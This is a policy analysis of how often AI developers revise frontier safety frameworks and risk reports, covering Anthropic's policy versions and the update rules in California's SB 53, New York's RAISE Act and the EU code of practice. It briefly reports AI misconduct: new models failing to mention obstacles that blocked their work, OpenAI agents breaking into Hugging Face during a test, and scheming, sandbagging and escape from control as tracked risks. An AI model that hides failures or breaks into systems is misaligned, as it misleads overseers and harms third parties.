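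Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed using *pretraining loss* to set common limits for developers. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. It doesn't measure the effect of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks such as coding or solving scientific problems.

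That omission can be large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1's AECI score was 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss but scored below o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had similar losses, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

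Kaplan also warns that developers could shift a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. A limit on loss might encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Loss is still useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a company that used loss alone to decide when to review a safety plan could miss an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4o to o1.

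### What can change without a new model

A model is one part of a larger system, and the developer or its customers can change the rest at any time.

Customers can change what an AI system can do without changing the model, by connecting it to tools. Suppose a model can explain how to test a website for security flaws but cannot visit websites. If a customer connects it to a web browser and a program that runs its code, it can try the methods, see what fails and try again. The developer may not know about this, especially if anyone can download the model and run it privately.

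Developers let users choose how much computation, or "effort", a model spends on a problem. Willison had GPT-6.2 Astra draw a pelican riding a bicycle at several effort settings. The drawing cost about 12 cents at "high" and 89 cents at "max", and the "max" drawing had more detailed feathers and a wing on the handlebars. The same setting applies to other work, so a developer that tests for dangerous abilities at low effort may underestimate what someone could get from the model by paying for more.

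**Instructions and safeguards.** OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its programming tool. The same model can therefore behave differently in Codex and in another company's product. A developer can also increase the risk without making the model more capable, by loosening a filter that blocks dangerous requests or by placing fewer restrictions on selected customers.

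Keverenge reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon. OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, they had tested a slightly different model from the one the public received under the same name.

These changes are the AI equivalent of the modifications that reactor operators and chemical companies have to screen. But a reactor operator controls its own plant, whereas thousands of customers can attach new tools to a model.

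### Use inside the company

Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so a hazard can appear months before the release date. An unreleased model with access to the company's systems could damage them or help to train a flawed successor, and someone could steal it. Like a chemical plant, such a model is dangerous from the time its operator starts running it, whether or not the operator has sold anything yet.

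Including recent internal models also raises the estimated acceleration of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It also makes it much less plausible that Anthropic made one unusual jump, with its Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate, an explanation that public models alone could support. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public can. The figure is loose, but it means even a released model may accomplish more inside the company than outside it.

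In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that outsiders cannot see what happens inside these labs. The company proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents on its systems, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators regular access. Figures like these could prompt a review of a safety plan before a release, but for now each company chooses what to disclose.

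### Does a more capable model mean a greater hazard?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials would still take years unless somebody finds a faster way to run them. Two of them made a longer case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

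They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. Most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use easily checked tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the open-ended task of producing research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. A similar gap had appeared in programming a year earlier. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), an agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the programming result is now useful mainly as a reason to interpret test scores carefully.

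For safety plans, this suggests that a model's abilities can grow much faster than the danger it poses. A model might answer more biology questions correctly without making an attack much more likely, if the main obstacles are obtaining materials and working skilfully in a laboratory. The improvement METR estimates may also overstate the growth in danger, because METR measured it on well-specified tasks.

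The argument is weaker where the dangerous task is easy to check. A hacker knows almost at once whether a break-in has worked, so models improve fastest at this kind of work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents did not have to wait for any organisation to adopt a new technology. Criminals would also avoid many of the bottlenecks that delay a new medicine, such as regulatory approval.

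A safety plan must also allow for the most dangerous use of a model, which may be far from typical. If most companies take years to learn to use AI agents but one skilled group learns in a week, the slowness of the majority offers little protection. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they want society to become more resilient because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

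Their argument justifies counting only some releases as relevant changes. If only one in five of Anthropic's new models altered the hazard, the hazard would change about every 11 months at the 2025 release pace. A yearly review would then usually cover one such change, and a five-year review would cover five or six.

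## How often do AI developers revise their own safety frameworks?

Anthropic issued nine versions of its frontier framework between September 2023 and July 2026, typically about six weeks apart. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised theirs less often. All three make revisions more often than the five-year cycle for chemical sites, but a chemical company cannot rewrite the law that sets its duties. A frontier framework contains both the developer's account of the dangers and the rules it has promised to follow, so a revision can update the plan, weaken it, or do both.

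### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a document and that 11 others have since followed. The table draws on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | In effect from | Days since previous version | Main changes |
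|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Added a threshold for helping moderately resourced states develop weapons; split the AI research threshold in two |
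| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Reduced the range of insiders whom the security measures must be able to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite: introduced regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals; dropped the implied promise to pause if risks were too high |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
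| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; refined the rules for reports on single models |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Revised the AI research threshold again; let Risk Reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication |

The median gap between versions of Anthropic's policy is 43.5 days, but substantial changes were less frequent. The two big revisions came 13 months after version 1.0 and 16 months after version 2.0. Some of the other versions made only small corrections. Anthropic issued version 3.1 partly because readers had found unclear wording in version 3.0.

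When Anthropic (2026) last updated the web page for its safety policy, on 2 December, version 3.4 was still current and almost five months old. In those months the company had released several leading models and announced that it had met one of the policy's main thresholds.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets no interval for its own review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of what changed, no later than the day it takes effect. Outsiders can see the changes, but they may get no warning and have no power to object.

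### The tests that finished three days late

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety policy allowed three months between full rounds of tests for dangerous abilities. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round three days late. It disclosed the delay in its public log of the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) and said the extra days had let its teams improve their "elicitation", the work of drawing out everything a model can do. Version 2.0 then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

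The argument is plausible. Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests without these techniques can make a model look safer than it is, and repeating them more often would not fix that.

Anthropic missed the deadline by about 3 per cent of the three-month interval and responded by doubling the interval to six months. At its 2025 pace, the company would release one or two new leading models in three months and almost three in six. A chemical company that finished its five-year review three days late could not choose to extend its next review interval to ten years.

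Version 2.0 also had a second trigger, which required Anthropic to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Unlike a six-month limit, this trigger comes sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's example of doubled progress is effective compute growing 81-fold over a period in which it would normally grow ninefold. If that period is a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months at the normal rate and less than four at the doubled rate. The current policy has no compute trigger.

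### Risk Reports and the updates between them

Since version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) introduced these reports as a more systematic version of a document it wrote about its safeguards in May 2025. Each report covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff use, assesses the overall risk, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify it. A new model does not by itself require a new Risk Report.

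The first Risk Report appeared in February 2026, and a newer model soon fell outside its scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

Version 3.4 introduced a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before a report is published. The report need not fully cover anything after that date. Anthropic wanted to make the reports thorough without having to add last-minute changes. If it used the full 30 days and then waited six months to publish again, the information would be one month old when the first report was published and seven months old when the next one came out.

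Anthropic can also owe an analysis of a single model between Risk Reports. These "off-cycle updates" resemble the update triggers in industrial law. Under the current wording, Anthropic must publish one in two situations:

- It releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than all the models whose main risks it has already analysed in public.
- It decides that a model in internal use could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

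In the second situation, the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its decision, which may be well after staff begin using the model. If the decision took two months, the public could wait three months for the analysis.

Anthropic compares new models with those it has already analysed, so several small improvements could together trigger an update. But an analysis in a system card counts. If every new model's system card covers these risks, the baseline rises with each release, and each step on its own may not look significant.

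Safeguards can change between reports too. Anthropic promises either to follow the practices it has described or to report noteworthy departures, usually in the next Risk Report. In that report, it must also reassess whether its decisions to start using more dangerous models internally still seem reasonable. American reactor operators also report many of their changes afterwards, but they may take up to two years to do so.

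### How the August 2026 report aged

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new rule on coverage dates. It described the situation on 15 July, and Anthropic published it on 14 August, the last day the rule allowed. It covered "Model 2", an unreleased model that staff already used heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

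The part about AI research became outdated fastest. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It compares that pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

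Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how Anthropic's position changed in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the coverage date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | The report's coverage date | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report, putting the acceleration at less than a factor of two | 30 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened | 103 |
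| 2 November | It adds that this has happened before, and that it may "imminently" meet the threshold | 110 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its view that the August report understated the acceleration | 113 |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 states that the model has not met the threshold, but that this is uncertain | 117 |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold | 118 |

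The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because the first was about one model, and the second was about the company's overall progress and the models it expected to build.

The November decision does not prove that the August report was wrong when Anthropic published it. METR had doubts about the July models, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold, according to Zinner. The disagreement was partly about wording. Brinsa writes that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

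Anthropic could also have relied on forecasts in August, because the policy already allowed it to count a doubling that it expected. Outsiders cannot tell whether its forecasts changed between July and November or it interpreted them differently. The filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the forecasts METR had seen, so METR could not publish them.

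Anthropic announced its new conclusion 88 days after publishing the report. Even on a three-month schedule, the next Risk Report would not yet have been due. The rules on off-cycle updates did not clearly apply either, because they concern individual models and this conclusion was about a trend. The public therefore learned from a document written for investors that the company had met a major safety threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the policy's web page, although the company had promised to publish more about the acceleration soon.

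In the filing, Anthropic explained that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time test scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is already finished. Allowing the company to act on forecasts gives it more time to prepare, but outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a test result, especially if they cannot see the forecast.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

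OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025, 16 months later. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had issued two versions of its framework, Google DeepMind three and Anthropic four.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set themselves a review interval. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI committed to reviewing it at least once a year. Google DeepMind made a similar promise in September 2025 and said it would act sooner if it had reason to think that the framework was no longer adequate or that the company was not following it. A company can complete a yearly review without changing its framework.

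Because OpenAI took so long to first revise its framework, the framework lacked provisions for scheming, the danger in Pistillo's example. The April 2025 version added related dangers as subjects for research, including models that deliberately do badly on tests or undermine their safeguards.

The two companies also made opposite changes on persuasion and manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Neither decision is obviously careless, but the difference shows that developers have not settled which risks belong in a frontier framework.

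### Learning or loosening?

A company may revise its framework because it has learned something or because an old promise has become inconvenient. The timing of the change and whether the company replaced what it removed give some indication of the reason.

Several of Anthropic's changes seem to reflect lessons from experience. Version 1.0 specified some tests in advance, but the company found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them each time. Versions 3.2 and 3.4 also added checks on the company by letting the trust request an outside review and requiring Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted part of a Risk Report. But version 3.4 also reduced how many employees could read the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

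Anthropic made other changes shortly before the old wording could have required more work from it. Version 2.2, in May 2025, dropped the requirement that its stricter security standard stop sophisticated insiders from stealing models. Anthropic first put that standard into effect the same month. It argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model would add little to the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change well before it had to meet the standard.

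The February 2026 revision also came at an awkward time. Version 2.2 had included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that it was getting harder to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Williams and Freund note that the promise of an affirmative case disappeared too. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold.

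Anthropic then revised the higher threshold twice. In April, it clarified that "double the rate of progress" refers to what models can do, not how productive researchers are. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were merely preventing a slowdown. Suppose models have been improving by ten units a year. Without AI tools they would now improve by only four, but with the tools they still improve by ten. The tools make progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but this does not count under the July wording because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic wanted the threshold to identify the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and steady progress would not show that.

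The July change took effect a week before the coverage date of the report that found the threshold had not been met. Even if Anthropic made the change to avoid meeting the threshold, it at most delayed the decision, because Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later under the same wording.

The most disputed change is the removal of the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed those words. In the current version, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. In the second case, it would delay until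 its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. Otherwise, Anthropic recommends the strictest measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

The old promise always had exceptions. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stresses that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but admits that people could easily get the impression it was binding.

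In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky is right that the exceptions were in the text, but an exception in a footnote does little to help people who made plans based on the summary. Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic did not correct people who took the promise to be firm.

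Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. If it paused while less careful companies continued, it could lose its influence and its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. Some of the strongest security measures may be impossible without government help. The company also found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

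The last reason justifies changing how the company judges thresholds, but does not by itself justify weakening what the company must do after a model crosses one. The case for weakening those requirements depends on the argument about competitors, which is harder to test because no leading developer has paused long enough to show what its rivals would do.

Anthropic partly replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals it describes as ambitious but not binding. The company says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it failed to reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, so outsiders can compare the old wording with the new. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways round its safeguards that worked at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty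 programme combined, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reported that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026. Williams and Freund welcome the goals but point out that the company chooses them and judges its own progress.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

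Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, crossing the automated research threshold commits the company mainly to security projects, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and more outside scrutiny. Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared that threshold met based on forecasts, rather than waiting for a current model to cross it. That fits the argument that milder consequences make a company more candid. But at the time, Anthropic was still working out what the decision implied and had not committed to stopping or delaying any model as a result.

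## What do AI laws require when a model or a framework changes?

California, New York and the EU all expect the largest AI developers to review their frontier frameworks at least once a year, while a chemical company must review its safety report at least every five years. They also expect a separate document for each new model by about the day of its release. Developers don't have to wait for an official to approve either document. The main difference is that the EU's code of practice lists events that call for an earlier review, while the American laws leave most of that to the developer.

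### California's rules for the framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies mainly to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a frontier framework, review it at least once a year, and update it "as appropriate". Like the operator of a British chemical site, the company can finish a review without changing anything, but unlike the operator, it does not have to tell anyone.

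SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company will revisit it, "including any criteria that trigger updates", but the law names no event that requires a review before the yearly one. A company could set strict criteria, such as requiring a review after every serious incident. The word "any" suggests that it could also set none and wait for the yearly review.

Under SB 53, if the company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term. A company that considered a reworded threshold to be a clarification might therefore not justify the change.

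Thirty days is also longer than some framework versions last. Anthropic replaced versions 3.1 and 3.2 of its policy after 27 days each. Anthropic promises to publish each version by the day it takes effect, but a company that made material changes as quickly and took the full 30 days to publish them could replace a version before the public had seen it.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework, which used to be a voluntary commitment, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty. If the law had applied in 2024, when Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, the delay could have been a violation. But SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes its reasons, so Anthropic could still have lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, as it later did.

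### New models and internal use in California

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough.

The developer also decides what counts as a substantial modification, and its framework must explain how it decides. An American reactor operator makes a similar judgement about its own changes, but it must apply eight criteria written by the regulator. Two companies could both comply with SB 53 while reaching different conclusions about whether the same improvement to a model needs a report.

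"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model used only by the company's staff therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is. Instead, a large developer must send confidential summaries of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company proposes in writing. This schedule covers only reporting, and SB 53 does not set how often the developer must assess that risk.

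### A definition that can go out of date

Most of SB 53's duties apply only if the company is large enough and the model took enough computing power to train (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Soon after the governor signed the law, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the true number may have been even lower. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic thinks it trains its models more efficiently.

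Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years). The governor signed SB 53 a little over 14 months before McCandlish spoke, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover models with roughly the same abilities as those 10²⁶ covered at the signing. Further efficiency gains would immediately start to bring models with those abilities below the new threshold.

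SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Even with a lower threshold, the break-in might not have been reportable. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The definition mostly covers death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape control can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injured nobody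 and cost less than $1 billion could easily fall outside the definition.

California's legislature expected its definitions to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must favour definitions that let a company work out before training whether the law will cover it, and that outsiders can check. These aims are hard to meet together. A company can plan its use of computing power in advance, but it has to test a model to learn what the model can do. However, developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

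The department can only advise. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Changing the threshold now takes a new law, and a bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, more than two years after the governor signed the original law. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the equivalent threshold without a new act of parliament.

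### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a timetable for these duties. Companies choose whether to sign the code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

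Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties under the AI Act through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

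A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that the company is not following it. Examples include a material change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one, less effective safeguards, and a change in a model's abilities. Likely future changes also count.

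The company has to judge the framework against both its current models and those it expects to develop over the next 12 months. It must also list any times it failed to follow the framework. The framework must estimate when the company will have a model in a higher risk category than any it has reached so far. If that happens much sooner than estimated, the company will have a written record that the framework was prepared for slower progress. After confirming an updated framework, the company has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, with a log of what changed and why. California receives only what the company publishes, and the company can redact trade secrets and security information.

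**Checks during development.** The framework must set "trigger points" for lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. A company might run them every month, each time training compute doubles, when a new group of users gets access, or when it gives the model new tools. If the results are worrying, the company must broaden the assessment or carry out a full one. It chooses the trigger points but must justify them to the AI Office. These checks are meant to catch dangerous abilities during training, before the model's release would require a report.

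A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and must give the AI Office the model report by the time the model is released. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape, for example through a new training method that others could copy.

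The company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples match the three ways in which a plan can go stale:

- The model changes, through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- Knowledge changes, because researchers have found better ways to test models or an incident has revealed something new.
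- The surroundings change, because people use the model differently or build it into other systems.

If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. If something else requires the update, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. Seveso authorities have a similarly open-ended period for examining safety reports.

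This list is much wider than California's trigger. If customers make an existing model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools, SB 53 requires no new transparency report, because the developer has released nothing. Under the code, the company would have to reassess the model as soon as it had reasonable grounds to think its earlier conclusion was wrong. To do that, it must know what its customers have done, so the code also requires it to monitor each model until the model is retired.

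A company must send an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. There are three exceptions: the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed; the company will release a more capable model in less than a month; or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

At their 2025 pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would each release two or three leading models in six months. An older model might no longer be among the company's most capable when the model's update fell due, so the backstop would rarely apply. Many customers could still be using the older model, and the company would have to rely on the list of events to notice that its report was out of date.

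The exception for similar models spares developers from repeating reports when a second one may add little, such as when they release a cheaper version of a model they have already assessed. The developer has to justify that the earlier model is a safe reference and that the new one is at least as safe. To avoid the six-month update, it must be able to show this for every systemic risk it has identified. It may then also skip the public summary, which the code otherwise requires where publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risk. Developers should find it hard to use the exception for a clearly stronger model, because the code treats models as similar only if they have materially similar abilities. But the developer makes the first judgement about how much better a model can be before it no longer counts as similar.

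### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the two laws share a compute threshold, which also counts later training, a $500 million revenue threshold and a yearly review requirement. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the change within 30 days and give its reasons. As in California, the framework must explain how the developer decides when a modified model requires an updated framework. The act also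 requires a transparency report, which is aimed more at the public than the framework is.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act had defined large developers by their use of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. A repeat offender could still pay three times as much per violation in New York as in California.

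New York also has a new office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the act and might use them to clarify terms the legislature left vague. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, to decide which federal incident-reporting rules a developer may follow instead of the state's.

The RAISE Act copies California's 10²⁶ compute threshold, so it will start with a gap that has already appeared there. A company that trains a leading model with less compute will not have to publish a transparency report for it in either state.

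### Why the plan belongs to the company

Other states are taking a similar approach. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

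The case for leaving the contents to developers is much the same as for safety reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who could lock in bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can use to check their claims and write better laws later.

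Each company has one plan for all its models partly because a capability threshold is more credible if the company sets it before seeing the test results. A company that wrote a new framework for every model could adjust the threshold to suit the model it was about to release. Another reason is that many precautions are not specific to one model. The same security team guards all the company's models against theft, and the same managers can stop a release. Because the rules already exist, the report on each model can be short enough to finish by the release date.

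*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, takes the idea further and argues that a company's characteristics should also determine whether the law applies to it. The law might cover companies that spend a very large sum on AI research and development, instead of companies with a model above a compute threshold. Training compute is an increasingly poor guide to a model's ability, partly because models can now improve by using more computation on each answer. Companies also alter their models continually, so a law about models repeatedly raises the question of when an altered model is a new one. And some of the worst risks, such as the theft of a model or the careless use of an unreleased one, come from what a company does before it releases anything.

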